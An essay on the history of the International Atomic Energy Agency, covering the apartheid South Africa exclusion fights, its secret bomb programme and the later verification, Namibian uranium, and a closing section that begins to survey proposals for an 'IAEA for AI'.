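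Developing states have long asked for assistance that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". They argue that the Statute makes aid a main task of the agency, so members should fund it as reliably as inspections. Donors can reply that inspections protect everyone, while a hospital project mainly benefits one country. That distinction is reasonable, but it is weaker when applied to states that accepted inspections on the understanding that they would get help in return.

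### Was the aid propaganda?

The historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin argues in *The Wretched Atom* (2021) that governments used the promise of peaceful nuclear technology as a political weapon. American officials promised poor countries abundant energy, better crops and cures for disease, partly to draw attention away from American hydrogen bombs. Later governments used the same promises to gain influence over other countries' weapons programmes and to secure uranium and oil. In Hamblin's account, these aims often came before the needs of the recipients.

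In 1959, as France prepared to test its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara, neighbouring Tunisia asked the IAEA for help in measuring the fallout. The request was modest and technical, but the agency refused it. Helping Tunisia would have embarrassed France, a leading member of the Board.

But Tunisia then obtained monitoring equipment from the United States, whose diplomats first cleared the arrangement with the French. The Americans had their own political reasons for agreeing, but Tunisia still got the measurements it wanted and gained some influence in Washington and Paris. Recipients could use the great powers' interest in publicity for their own purposes.

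Some of the agency's projects have also produced results that are hard to dismiss as propaganda. By 1997, the IAEA had helped Tanzania to rid Unguja, the main island of Zanzibar, of tsetse flies, which spread a disease that kills cattle. Scientists sterilised male flies with radiation and released them by the million, so that wild females mated without producing young.

Hamblin's argument is stronger on the largest promise, cheap electricity. Africa has only one operating nuclear power station, Koeberg near Cape Town, which the apartheid government bought from a French-led consortium.

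## Why was apartheid South Africa excluded from the agency's work but never expelled?

South Africa's opponents took away its Board seat in June 1977 and shut its delegates out of the General Conference in December 1979. Each step needed only a simple majority. Suspending South Africa's membership required two-thirds of the Conference and a finding that it had persistently violated the Statute, and the Conference kept postponing that decision. The Conference could not have expelled South Africa, because the Statute has no procedure for expelling a member.

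### What each route required

| Route | Test | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation to the Board (Article VI) | Which African member was most advanced in atomic technology, including uranium production | The Board, every year, by simple majority | Egypt replaced South Africa in June 1977 |
| Credentials (the Conference's rules of procedure) | Whether a delegation had the right papers from its government | The General Conference, at each session, by simple majority | The Conference rejected South Africa's papers on 5 December 1979 |
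| Suspension (Article XIX) | Whether a member had persistently violated the Statute or an agreement made under it | The General Conference, by two-thirds, after a recommendation from the Board | The Board recommended suspension in June 1987, but the Conference never decided |

None of these tests concerned apartheid, and South Africa had a good claim to pass the first two. That did not help it much, because a majority that wanted a different result could vote for it.

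Article XIX also contains a milder penalty, the loss of voting rights, for members that fall two years behind with their contributions. India's delegate complained in 1986, according to the IAEA, that South Africa had "again cleverly managed" to avoid this, presumably by paying just enough in time.

### From protest to a formal request

In the mid-1960s, twenty member states issued a declaration against South Africa's place in the agency, but the Board kept designating it for a seat every year. Similar protests had more effect in the UN organisations for food, health and labour, and South Africa had withdrawn from all three by the end of 1964. It had better reasons to stay in the agency, where it still had its Board seat.

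The campaign's chances improved in 1973, when the Board gained ten elected seats. Anger at South Africa was also rising. In June 1976 its police shot schoolchildren protesting in Soweto, and soon afterwards the country ordered the two French reactors for Koeberg.

When the General Conference met in Rio de Janeiro that September, African delegates connected the reactors with apartheid. Niger's delegate feared that a minority defending its privileges would make nuclear power "the weapon of their own survival", according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninetieth Plenary Meeting* (1977). Ghana's delegate criticised France for supplying the technology and thought that leaving South Africa in the African seat would hold back nuclear development across the continent. Sudan's delegate said that South Africa was not entitled to be a member.

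Twenty-four states then sponsored a resolution, the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), asking the Board to review South Africa's seat and report back in a year. They argued that the apartheid government could not represent Africa's interests in the agency and had no cooperation "whatsoever" with the rest of Africa in the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

Some members had reservations, but the Conference's Brazilian president saw no need for a vote, and the resolution passed without one, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-First Plenary Meeting* (1977). The Philippine delegate called it the first session at which developing states had shown their determination to play a greater part in the agency.

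South Africa's delegate replied in writing the same day. He argued in the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976) that the Board could consider only how advanced a country was and where it was located. He wrote that no Conference resolution could change that, and that the agency could ignore its Statute "only at the risk of its own destruction".

### The Board chooses Egypt

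In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa. Egypt already held a two-year elected seat on the Board, which the Conference had given it in Rio. Its move to the designated seat left the elected one empty, and that September Senegal won it with 75 of the 76 valid votes in the Conference, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978). The campaign had therefore removed South Africa from the Board and brought in another African state without amending the Statute.

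The choice of Egypt over South Africa is hard to defend on technical grounds. South Africa was a major uranium producer with a research reactor, a pilot enrichment plant and two power reactors on order. Egypt was still planning its first power station, which it hoped to open in 1982. According to Mayhew, Egypt had argued in 1956 that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. The Statute did not include this requirement, and Egypt benefited from its absence 21 years later.

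The majority had the stronger argument about the seat's purpose, because reserving a seat for a region achieves little if the country that holds it has no dealings with its neighbours. But Article VI refers only to where the most advanced state is located, so the text supported South Africa. South Africa was less convincing when it treated the text as neutral, since Sole had helped to write it with his own country in mind.

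Zaire's delegate welcomed the change at the 1977 Conference. He knew that many delegations feared for the "delicate balance" on the Board, but said that this balance, once between East and West, now had to be between advanced and developing countries.

### Papers in order

South Africa could still attend the General Conference. Nigeria tried to prevent it from attending by challenging South Africa's credentials. The General Committee, a small steering group, examined credentials at each session and reported to the full Conference.

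In Rio, most of the Committee had condemned apartheid, and the Conference's president called this "a serious censure". The Conference still accepted South Africa's credentials.

The Committee's report, *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (IAEA, 1977), lists South Africa among 73 members whose papers were in order. The United States was among 15 whose papers were not, along with Algeria, Kenya, Senegal and Zambia. The Committee let all 15 take part on the understanding that they would send proper papers later. It was evidently lenient about paperwork, and the objections to South Africa were not about its papers.

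Nigeria's representative said openly that credentials were "not only a technical question" and that the Committee should also consider whether a member followed the Statute's principles. The American, British, West German and Japanese representatives wanted the Committee to check the documents without judging the character of governments.

The Soviet representative supported Nigeria, but he also refused to accept the credentials of South Korea and of Chile, which had a right-wing military government. This gave the Western states a good argument that if delegates could reject a government because they disapproved of it, they were unlikely to stop at South Africa.

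The Conference accepted the Committee's report, so South Africa took part again. According to the Wilson Center's *One Hundred and Ninety-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1977), the South African delegate told the session that his country did not intend to develop nuclear weapons. However, South Africa had already prepared a secret test site in the Kalahari desert.

African and Asian states had meanwhile won the same argument in New York. In October 1974 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a Security Council resolution to expel South Africa from the UN. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, used South Africa's credentials to exclude it instead. The Assembly had already rejected them, and its president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that this meant South Africa could not take part. Members upheld the ruling by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions. South Africa remained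 a member of the UN but stayed away from the Assembly until 1979, when the Assembly rejected its credentials again.

### The vote in New Delhi

The 1979 Conference met in New Delhi under an Indian president, Homi Sethna. On 5 December, Nigeria challenged South Africa's credentials again. This time the General Committee supported Nigeria by seven votes to six, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980). The United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan voted against. Ecuador abstained on behalf of Latin America, though Cuba's delegate told the full Conference that not every Latin American country agreed.

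Before the debate, Director General Sigvard Eklund asked, "with reluctance", to speak. He reminded delegates that the agency had applied safeguards to South Africa's only operating reactor since June 1965. It would also inspect the two power reactors at Koeberg, due to open in 1981 and 1982. South Africa had promised to report its exports of nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons, and had begun preliminary talks about safeguards on a planned commercial enrichment plant.

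Eklund admitted that the talks did not cover the pilot enrichment plant, which was already running. But he thought South Africa might still join the NPT and open everything to inspection, and he had visited the country twice to encourage this. He asked the Conference to bear these facts in mind.

Delegates could conclude that South Africa would end inspections if it lost the vote, though he did not say so. Pakistan's delegate argued that making an exception for the agency to keep South Africa meeting its obligations would be "acquiescence in blackmail". Egypt's delegate thought South Africa's nuclear ambitions were themselves a reason to act, because a government that wanted the bomb was already in conflict with the Statute.

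India's delegate stressed that the proposal would not expel South Africa from the agency. India's position on South Africa had changed considerably since 1956, when Bhabha's regional formula helped South Africa gain a seat on the Board.

South Africa's delegate, de Villiers, pointed out that his credentials came from the same authorities that had issued them for the previous 22 sessions. He called the proposal "blatantly unconstitutional" and said the agency would regret the precedent. He also complained that other countries kept urging South Africa to cooperate on safeguards while making cooperation harder.

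At his request, the Conference voted by roll call, so every government had to state its position publicly. It rejected South Africa's credentials by 49 votes to 24, with 9 abstentions. Nineteen of the 24 votes against came from Western Europe and North America, and the others came from Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Africa itself. Turkey was the only NATO member to vote for rejection. Mexico, Peru, Ecuador and Cuba also voted for it, while six other Latin American countries, including Argentina and Brazil, abstained.

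Finland's delegate made the best legal objection, which was that rejecting South Africa's credentials amounted to suspending its membership rights, and the Conference could do that only under Article XIX. The credentials vote bypassed that article, which exists to protect members from hostile majorities.

Excluding abstentions, the 49 of 73 votes narrowly met the higher two-thirds threshold anyway, though one switched vote would have left them short. But the Board had not recommended suspension in 1979, and some of the 49 might have hesitated to suspend South Africa.

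### Universality or exclusion?

Almost every Western delegate who opposed exclusion also condemned apartheid. In New Delhi, Kenya's delegate found this strange and asked them to act on their words. His impatience is understandable, but the Western delegates had a serious case against exclusion.

They argued mainly from universality, the principle that an international organisation should include every state, whatever its government. The principle also has a practical use for the IAEA, whose inspectors can go only where governments let them. The governments the agency most needs to keep as members may be the ones that other members most want to punish. Britain's delegate said in 1987 that excluding South Africa completely would make it even less likely to open all its plants to inspection, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Second Plenary Meeting* (1988).

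Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Community, added that suspending South Africa could set a precedent that endangered other countries' participation. There was already some evidence for this. In 1982, the year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the Conference narrowly rejected Israel's credentials, and the United States walked out and suspended its participation for several months. In 1985 the agency avoided another American walkout over an Arab motion for sanctions against Israel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Atom Agency Asks End to Nuclear Ties With S. Africa*.

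South Africa's critics answered that its government represented only the white minority. On this view, rejecting its delegates' credentials was a reasonable use of the procedure, because credentials are supposed to establish whom a delegate represents.

But the agency did not ask this about any other government. Many of those that voted against South Africa, including the Soviet Union and its allies, did not hold free elections either. In 1987 Venezuela's delegate argued that South Africa was different because it had made racism a constitutional principle, and the UN had been founded partly to oppose racial discrimination. He accepted that a technical organisation should normally leave such matters alone, but called South Africa "the exception which proved the rule".

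I find this a persuasive reason to treat South Africa differently. It answers the worry about precedent less well, because the next majority could declare its own exception.

Syria's delegate answered the Western appeal to universality by saying that anyone who failed to respect the principle should not benefit from it. The American delegate, Richard Kennedy, had already replied to this argument, saying that universality in an international organisation refers to membership, not to how a government treats its citizens. Kennedy was right about the word's meaning, but he did not explain why universal membership should matter more than racial equality.

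The old argument about whether the agency was technical or political also continued. John Herrington, the US energy secretary, wanted to keep politics out. Nigeria's oil minister, Rilwanu Lukman, called the distinction between technical and political matters "artificial", according to the 1987 newspaper report *Clash over S.A. at atomic agency talks*.

African delegates were right about the nuclear danger. South Africa already had nuclear weapons when Kennedy told the 1987 Conference that the available evidence did not prove it had acquired a nuclear weapons capability.

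### The suspension that never came to a vote

In the 1980s the campaign concentrated on South Africa's uninspected plants. In 1984 the Conference demanded "once again" that South Africa open all its nuclear installations to the agency, according to South African History Online's *28 September 1984*. A year later the Conference voted 88 to none to call on members to stop all nuclear cooperation with South Africa, the Los Angeles Times reported. The United States, Britain and 17 other countries abstained. The UN General Assembly welcomed this resolution and asked every international organisation that had not yet excluded South Africa to do so, according to the IAEA.

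In 1986 the Conference adopted another resolution, with the United States and France voting against it. In June 1987 the Board recommended that the Conference suspend South Africa's rights of membership. For the first time, South Africa's opponents had met one of the two procedural conditions in Article XIX.

South Africa's opponents still had to show that it had persistently violated the Statute, which does not mention apartheid. Their resolution, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1987), relied on two articles of the Statute that refer to the purposes and principles of the United Nations. They argued that the agency's work was based on those principles and that South Africa had violated them.

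This was a weak argument. Article III.B.1 governs how the agency conducts its own activities, while the relevant part of Article IV.B covers the admission of new members, and South Africa was a founding member. Kennedy said that nobody could bring the UN Charter into the Statute in this way. South Africa's refusal to open all its plants did not prove a violation either, because the Statute had never required it to open them all.

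South Africa also made a well-timed offer. On 21 September 1987, the day the Conference opened, President P.W. Botha announced that his government was willing to negotiate about joining the NPT. Syria's delegate thought the offer was a trick to win over wavering delegations. Australia's delegate said that the Conference should not even appear to reject it, because NPT membership would bring inspections of every South African nuclear plant.

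Four days later, the Conference decided to postpone the question until 1988. In 1988 it condemned South Africa "vehemently" and postponed the question for another year, according to the IAEA (1988). In 1989 Nigeria reintroduced the same text and claimed full support from the Asian group and nearly full support from the Latin American group, according to the IAEA.

A shortage of votes may not fully explain why South Africa was not suspended. If everyone who supported the 1985 resolution had voted for suspension, it would have received well over two-thirds of the vote, even if all 19 abstainers had opposed it. But a government could want South Africa's plants inspected without wanting to suspend a member, particularly one that had just offered to discuss the NPT. Venezuela, for example, supported postponement because it hoped to encourage negotiations.

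Suspension would also have changed little in practice, because South Africa had already lost its Board seat and no longer took part in the Conference. Cuba's delegate, who wanted suspension, said it would "merely legalize" what was already happening. The legal argument for suspension was weaker than the arguments for excluding South Africa from the Board and the Conference.

Other organisations had similar trouble with formal exclusion, though the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, voted to expel South Africa in 1979. A proposal that year to exclude it from the World Intellectual Property Organization fell short of a two-thirds majority, but an earlier decision already kept South Africa out of that organisation's meetings. The International Telecommunication Union also barred South Africa from meetings while leaving it a member.

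### Did exclusion weaken oversight?

The agency does not seem to have lost any inspections by excluding South Africa. The safeguards on Eklund's list came from agreements about particular reactors, which other countries had helped to build or supply. South Africa's duties under those agreements did not depend on a Board seat or a place at the Conference, and the inspections continued after it had lost both.

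The most important gap in safeguards was the pilot enrichment plant, which South Africa had built while still on the Board. After twenty years as a privileged member, it still would not let inspectors in. This weakens the Western argument that keeping South Africa in the agency would eventually bring full safeguards.

Exclusion may have made South Africa more stubborn, and the country might have opened the commercial enrichment plant sooner if its delegates had still been welcome. But exclusion didn't end contact. In July 1987, a month after the Board recommended suspension, the agency was still in touch with South Africa's minister of economic affairs and technology, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities*.

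Cuba's delegate argued that pressure worked, and gave Botha's announcement as an example. The timing suggests that he was at least partly right, since Botha made the offer just as the Conference was about to consider suspension. But South Africa did not join the NPT until 1991, and the agency had to wait four years after Botha's offer for inspections. By then Namibia was independent, Cuban troops had left Angola and the government was negotiating an end to apartheid. These changes probably mattered much more than anything the Conference did.

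### The return

After the 1994 election, the first in which South Africans of every race could vote, South Africa returned to the Board and again became the designated member for Africa. In October 2016 the Board elected the country's ambassador, Tebogo Seokolo, as its chairperson, according to Mining Weekly's *South African elected chair of world nuclear agency*. Sole had held the same post 57 years earlier.

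## What did the agency miss in South Africa and Namibia, and how was it later checked?

South Africa built six nuclear bombs while it was a member of the agency, without breaking its safeguards agreements, which covered particular reactors but not the plant that made the bomb material. In Namibia, which South Africa occupied unlawfully, the agency had almost no part in the uranium trade. Inspectors could check South Africa's production only after it joined the NPT in 1991, and its government admitted to building the bombs two years later.

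### Around the safeguards

The agreement on SAFARI-1, the American research reactor near Pretoria, covered the reactor and its fuel but not what South Africans learned from the Americans. From 1960, South Africa's Atomic Energy Board sent senior staff to train at American nuclear laboratories. The board's head, Ampie Roux, later called the early American help indispensable. The United States had limited its help to peaceful uses, but inspectors could not audit the knowledge the staff had gained.

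The returning scientists proposed a new way to enrich uranium and a reactor that would run on natural uranium. The government could not afford both and chose enrichment, hoping to sell a more valuable product and depend less on American fuel. On 20 July 1970, Prime Minister John Vorster announced the process to parliament. He said South Africa would use it peacefully and would accept safeguards on certain conditions. Construction of a pilot plant began in 1971 at Valindaba, next to the Board's research centre at Pelindaba.

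The plant stayed closed to inspectors. South African officials said inspections would leak commercial secrets. This concern was partly real, because they were looking for French and West German partners for a larger plant, but the secrecy also protected a weapons programme.

In March 1971 South Africa's minister of mines approved secret research on nuclear explosives, officially for mining and construction. The United States was studying similar uses. Sources differ on when the South African programme turned to weapons. The prime minister changed the aim to a limited nuclear deterrent in 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that later dismantled the bombs, says the aim was officially peaceful until about 1977. A US intelligence report quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear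 Weapons Program* dates the weapons programme to 1973.

The date matters because Cuban troops started arriving in Angola in large numbers in 1975, and a later date makes the bomb look more like a response to them. The earlier dates seem more likely because the agency's inspectors worked from official documents and interviews, and President F.W. de Klerk also gave 1974. Still, a bomb for digging and a bomb for deterrence need much of the same research, so the scientists may not have noticed much difference.

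They chose a gun-type design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to start the explosion. It uses a lot of uranium but is simple enough to build without a full nuclear test. They fired a scale model with a non-nuclear projectile in May 1974 and a full-sized version with natural uranium in 1976.

Workers dug two nuclear test shafts at Vastrap in the Kalahari desert. In August 1977 the superpowers noticed the site, apparently in satellite photographs, and put so much pressure on South Africa that it abandoned the site that month. The agency had no satellites and no right to visit. South Africa could not yet have exploded a nuclear bomb there, because the pilot plant had been fully running only since March and did not produce its first highly enriched uranium until January 1978. According to Stumpf, South Africa planned to test the first device with depleted uranium,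 which would not have caused a nuclear explosion.

The first complete bomb received its uranium in November 1979. Armscor, the state arms company, then took over and finished a second bomb in December 1982 and four more between 1987 and 1989, and it had the uranium core for a seventh. An accident at the pilot plant in August 1979 interrupted the supply of highly enriched uranium until July 1981. Stumpf puts the programme's total cost at less than 680 million rand, about $200 million at the exchange rate when he wrote.

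The government approved a strategy for using the bombs in April 1978:

1. It would neither confirm nor deny that it had them.
2. If an enemy threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States or other powers.
3. If they still did not step in, it would reveal the bombs publicly or test one underground.

The bombs were therefore meant largely to frighten Western governments into helping. In practice South Africa never went past the first stage.

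Stumpf also denies that South Africa caused the double flash over the South Atlantic on 22 September 1979, which many people took for a nuclear test, or helped another country carry out a test. The dates support his first denial, since South Africa's first bomb had no uranium core until November. But they do not rule out a test by another country, with or without South African help.

### What partial safeguards were worth

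After the United States stopped supplying fuel for SAFARI-1 in 1976, South Africa made its own at the Valindaba pilot plant. Inspectors could count the fuel at the reactor but could not visit Valindaba, which was also producing uranium for bombs. A clean record at SAFARI-1 was therefore almost no evidence of whether South Africa had a weapons programme. Fischer calls the Statute's original safeguards "clearly inadequate" to deter the spread of nuclear weapons, because they mainly covered individual plants or supplies of fuel.

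Partial safeguards had some effect. South Africa could not secretly take plutonium from its power reactors at Koeberg, because inspectors were accounting for the fuel. When officials considered making plutonium for weapons, they planned a separate reactor at Gouriqua on the Cape coast, which they never built. But this protection was of little use while the country could produce uranium for a bomb without inspection.

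A second, larger enrichment plant, for Koeberg's fuel, began starting up in 1984, also without inspections, despite the General Conference's demands for access.

### Uranium from an occupied country

South Africa had governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, since the First World War. The UN General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate over the territory in October 1966. In June 1971 the International Court of Justice advised, by 13 votes to two, that South Africa's presence there was illegal and that UN members must not support it.

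The British mining company Rio Tinto-Zinc (RTZ) developed its Rössing uranium mine during this period. It acquired rights to the deposit in August 1966, but the South African minister of mines did not authorise mining until 1968, after the UN had ended the mandate. The mine began producing in 1976.

RTZ needed buyers before it could raise the money to build the mine. *Defending the Investment* (Ndahangwapo, 2025) reconstructs the long-term contracts from company minutes and government archives. Prices are per pound of uranium oxide, the main component of yellowcake.

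| Buyer | Amount contracted | Agreed price |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority | 7,500 tons | $8.00 |
| Kansai Electric, Japan | 8,200 tonnes | $7.00 |
| Urangesellschaft, West Germany | 6,000 tonnes | $7.15 |
| Total, France | 15,000 tonnes | Not disclosed |
| Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran | 8,000 tonnes | Not disclosed |

By 1981, after its revolution, Iran had asked to cancel its remaining deliveries. Even without Iran, the contracts covered thousands of times the 10 tonnes of uranium that could be enough for a bomb. The buyers mainly wanted the uranium for power stations.

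Several of those involved in the trade knew it would look bad. According to Ndahangwapo, Kansai asked RTZ to keep its contract secret while Japan was seeking a seat on the UN Security Council, and RTZ sold the uranium through a Swiss subsidiary. The British government approved its first contract in 1968 on the understanding that the uranium would come mainly from Canada, but officials at Britain's atomic energy authority knew that RTZ hoped to supply it from Namibia.

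The UN General Assembly had set up the Council for Namibia to administer the territory until independence, but South Africa kept it out. On 27 September 1974 the Council issued Decree No. 1 for the Protection of the Natural Resources of Namibia. It prohibited anyone from mining or exporting Namibian resources without the Council's permission, and cancelled permits South Africa had issued. The decree allowed the Council to seize illegal cargoes and the ships carrying them, and a future Namibian government to claim damages.

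The General Assembly endorsed the decree that December, but the Security Council did not mention it in its resolution on Namibia a few days later. Britain and France, both customers of Rössing, had vetoes on the Council. In August 1976 a British minister told parliament that the government did not regard the decree as "legally valid" (Hansard, 1976). RTZ's chairman, Val Duncan, had said the year before that he was "not prepared to take any notice of what the United Nations say" about his contracts.

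The legal question was harder than Duncan made it sound. The court had already said that South Africa's presence was illegal, and *The United Nations council for Namibia with special emphasis on its Decree*, a University of Cape Town thesis, concludes that the Council had legitimate powers over the territory. But the Council needed national courts and customs officers to enforce the decree. Rössing had already been exporting for years when the Council announced in the 1980s, according to *Council for Namibia plans legal action to enforce Decree on resources*, that it would sue Urenco, a company that enriched Namibian uranium in the Netherlands.

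UN pressure had some effect. West Germany withdrew its support for Urangesellschaft's part in the mine after the Security Council told governments not to finance trade with Namibia, but the company raised the money privately and kept its contract.

The IAEA admitted Namibia as a member in 1983, with the Council representing it, but this gave inspectors no power over the Rössing mine. The mine sold yellowcake, and full safeguards started only at a later stage of processing. South Africa was also outside the NPT, so it was not bound by the treaty members' duty to report yellowcake exports.

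Inspectors counted the uranium once it reached a processing plant in a country with full safeguards. But they were checking whether anyone diverted it to weapons, so a buyer could pass with uranium from an illegally licensed mine. In Britain and France, which had nuclear weapons, the agency could inspect civilian plants, but only those that each government offered for inspection.

Safeguards starting at the mine would have recorded how much uranium left Namibia and who received it, which the Council had to hire consultants to find out. Publishing the records might have embarrassed Japan and France into buying elsewhere. But the safeguards would have depended on South Africa letting inspectors in, and even complete records would not have made British or French courts enforce the decree.

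### Reconstructing twenty years of production

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and its new safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. A few days later the General Conference asked the agency to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear material and plants was complete. Inspectors would therefore have to look for undeclared material as well as count what South Africa had declared.

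The list South Africa submitted on 30 October did not mention the former weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. By then the bombs no longer existed. Armscor had melted down their cores and returned the last of the uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the Board's successor, during the night of 5 to 6 September, ten days before the agreement took effect.

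Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to mention a finished programme, because the NPT applies only from the day a country joins. This is probably legally correct, and it meant South Africa could declare all its bomb-grade uranium without explaining what it had been for.

Inspectors began work in November 1991. They needed access to closed plants and to old operating and accounting records. In August 1992 they checked stocks at different sites almost simultaneously, which made it harder for material to be moved between sites and counted twice. By September 1993 they had made 22 trips and carried out more than 150 inspections.

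They also had to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant had made. An enrichment plant does not create uranium-235, so the amount going in should equal the amount coming out:

**U-235 in the natural uranium = U-235 in the enriched uranium + U-235 in the depleted uranium + losses**

If more material went in than the records could account for, South Africa might have hidden some of the product, or the records might have been wrong.

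The depleted uranium was the main difficulty. It filled more than 270 cylinders, which held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium did, according to Stumpf. The plant's operators had considered the depleted uranium nearly worthless, so they had not mixed the cylinders' contents evenly or measured them accurately enough for an audit. The plant had also lost uranium in chemical reactions unique to its process.

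If the cylinders held 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, for example, an error of 3 per cent would be 30 kilograms, more than the 25 kilograms that the agency treats as enough to make a bomb possible. A gap of that size could arise without anyone hiding material.

In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of undeclared material or plants. But its calculations showed "apparent discrepancies" at both enrichment plants. Inspectors went back four more times to compare the pilot plant's records with its running periods and shutdowns. They also estimated from thousands of records how much the plant could have produced and compared this with what South Africa had declared.

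By September 1993, IAEA inspectors had greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant and found it "reasonable to conclude" that South Africa's figures were consistent. The agency did not give the original or remaining discrepancy in kilograms, so outsiders could not judge how much material might still have been missing. It had left the larger plant for later because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium. According to South African History Online's *SA signs Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, the agency announced in 1995 that it was satisfied that all the material had been accounted for.

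This conclusion was careful but not proof, because a small hidden stock could still have fitted within the measurement errors. But two methods gave compatible answers, South Africa let inspectors visit additional places on request, and the IAEA had no information suggesting secret plants.

### After the speech

On 24 March 1993, de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear bombs and taken them apart. Two agency inspectors who happened to be in the country visited some of the weapons buildings the next day.

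Until the speech, the agency's inspectors had been accounting for uranium. Now they had to work out how South Africa had built its bombs, whether it had destroyed all of them and whether it could easily start again. According to *South Africa* (2023), an archive summary, nobody had asked the agency to verify the dismantling of nuclear explosives before. It brought in weapons experts to help.

The team inspected the factories, storage vaults and test site, and interviewed people who had run the programme. It compared Armscor's records of bomb uranium with the Atomic Energy Corporation's and concluded that all the uranium had been returned. It also checked serial numbers on surviving parts against the logbooks of each bomb's construction.

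But South Africa had destroyed much of the other evidence. De Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents on 17 March, and his officials finished on 23 March, the day before his speech. Destroying the bomb designs was reasonable because they could help another country build weapons, and the inspectors recommended destroying the sensitive drawings and parts that remained. South Africa could still have let weapons experts see the documents first.

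Nobody had ever recorded how workers dismantled the first bomb, or how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme. South African officials said that they had considered this uranium ordinary metal of little nuclear significance, which illustrates Hecht's argument about what counts as nuclear. The team had no sign that large amounts were missing, but it could not audit this material as fully as the bomb-grade uranium.

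In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and concrete. The work had to make reopening the shafts harder or more expensive than digging new ones. South Africa also gave the agency a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the programme, which Stumpf describes as access "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason".

South Africa's openness went beyond what the treaty required. It made the investigation much easier, but it also makes the case a poor test of what inspectors could establish in a country that wanted to keep its bombs.

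### Why did South Africa disarm?

Stumpf gives most weight to security. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed on independence for Namibia and the withdrawal of Cuban troops, who had numbered as many as 50,000. The Cold War was also ending. He says the bombs no longer served a purpose and could become a liability.

The fading threat is a large part of the answer, but it does not explain everything. The government had already limited the programme to seven bombs in September 1985, when, as Stumpf admits, its situation had hardly improved. When de Klerk cancelled the programme, Armscor was still preparing to expand and was just finishing new laboratories for more advanced weapons.

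The change of president therefore seems important. De Klerk took office in September 1989 and soon asked for a plan to dismantle the bombs. He approved the plan in principle that November. The pilot enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990, the day before he lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement.

Some people suspect that the white government disarmed so that an ANC government would not inherit the bomb. The timing fits, and so does the fact that the government destroyed the designs before telling the public. A serving official like Stumpf would have had little reason to admit such a motive. But South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium under safeguards, so the new government did inherit the hardest part of a bomb to make. Joining the NPT also helped end South Africa's isolation, which gave De Klerk another reason to disarm.

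The effect of sanctions is harder to assess. Stumpf argues that they backfired and that the American refusal to supply reactor fuel, which began in 1976, probably pushed South Africa towards building weapons. But by then the government had already approved research on nuclear explosives, scientists had fired a model of the gun and work on the test shafts had begun, so the fuel ban at most made South Africa more determined.

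By his own account, South Africa saw no point in joining the NPT while apartheid kept it isolated, and joining became attractive as other countries recognised its reforms. If so, sanctions increased the reward for giving up the bomb, even though they had not stopped South Africa from building it.

Direct American pressure had a more limited effect. South Africa closed the Kalahari site in 1977 under pressure from the United States and the other powers, but its first bomb was ready two years later. The United States, and later Britain and the Soviet Union, discussed the NPT with South Africa during the 1980s without persuading it to join. Because the United States had cut off nuclear trade, it had much less left to threaten to withhold.

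Prestige probably mattered too. Under apartheid, nuclear technology had helped the government present white South Africa as a modern Western country. By the early 1990s, the government could gain more standing in Africa by disarming. On 2 June 1995, negotiators meeting at Pelindaba, where South Africa had built its first bomb, finished drafting a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of Africa.

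## What would the proposed "IAEA for AI" do?

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" vary widely. The mildest would have an international body write safety standards and keep a register of security failures. The most drastic would ban the training of more powerful AI models everywhere and allow governments to use military force against a data centre used to break the ban. Only the drastic proposals include anything like the IAEA's safeguards, and they go much further than the IAEA Statute.

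The comparison became popular in 2023. That May, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted an authority that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea in June.

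Academics published two designs that summer. Ho and colleagues' *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described four separate bodies: one to build scientific consensus, one to set standards and monitor compliance, one to widen access to the technology and one to do safety research. Trager and colleagues' *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

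In October 2023 a group of experts called for a treaty that would limit compute, the processing power used to train AI models. According to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), they also wanted a joint safety laboratory and a compliance commission like the IAEA. A year later, according to Fortune (2024), another group of scientists wanted national AI authorities first and an international body only in the long term. Altman again called for a body like the IAEA in a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, but he offered no draft text. Four written proposals are more detailed.

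### Four texts

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign.

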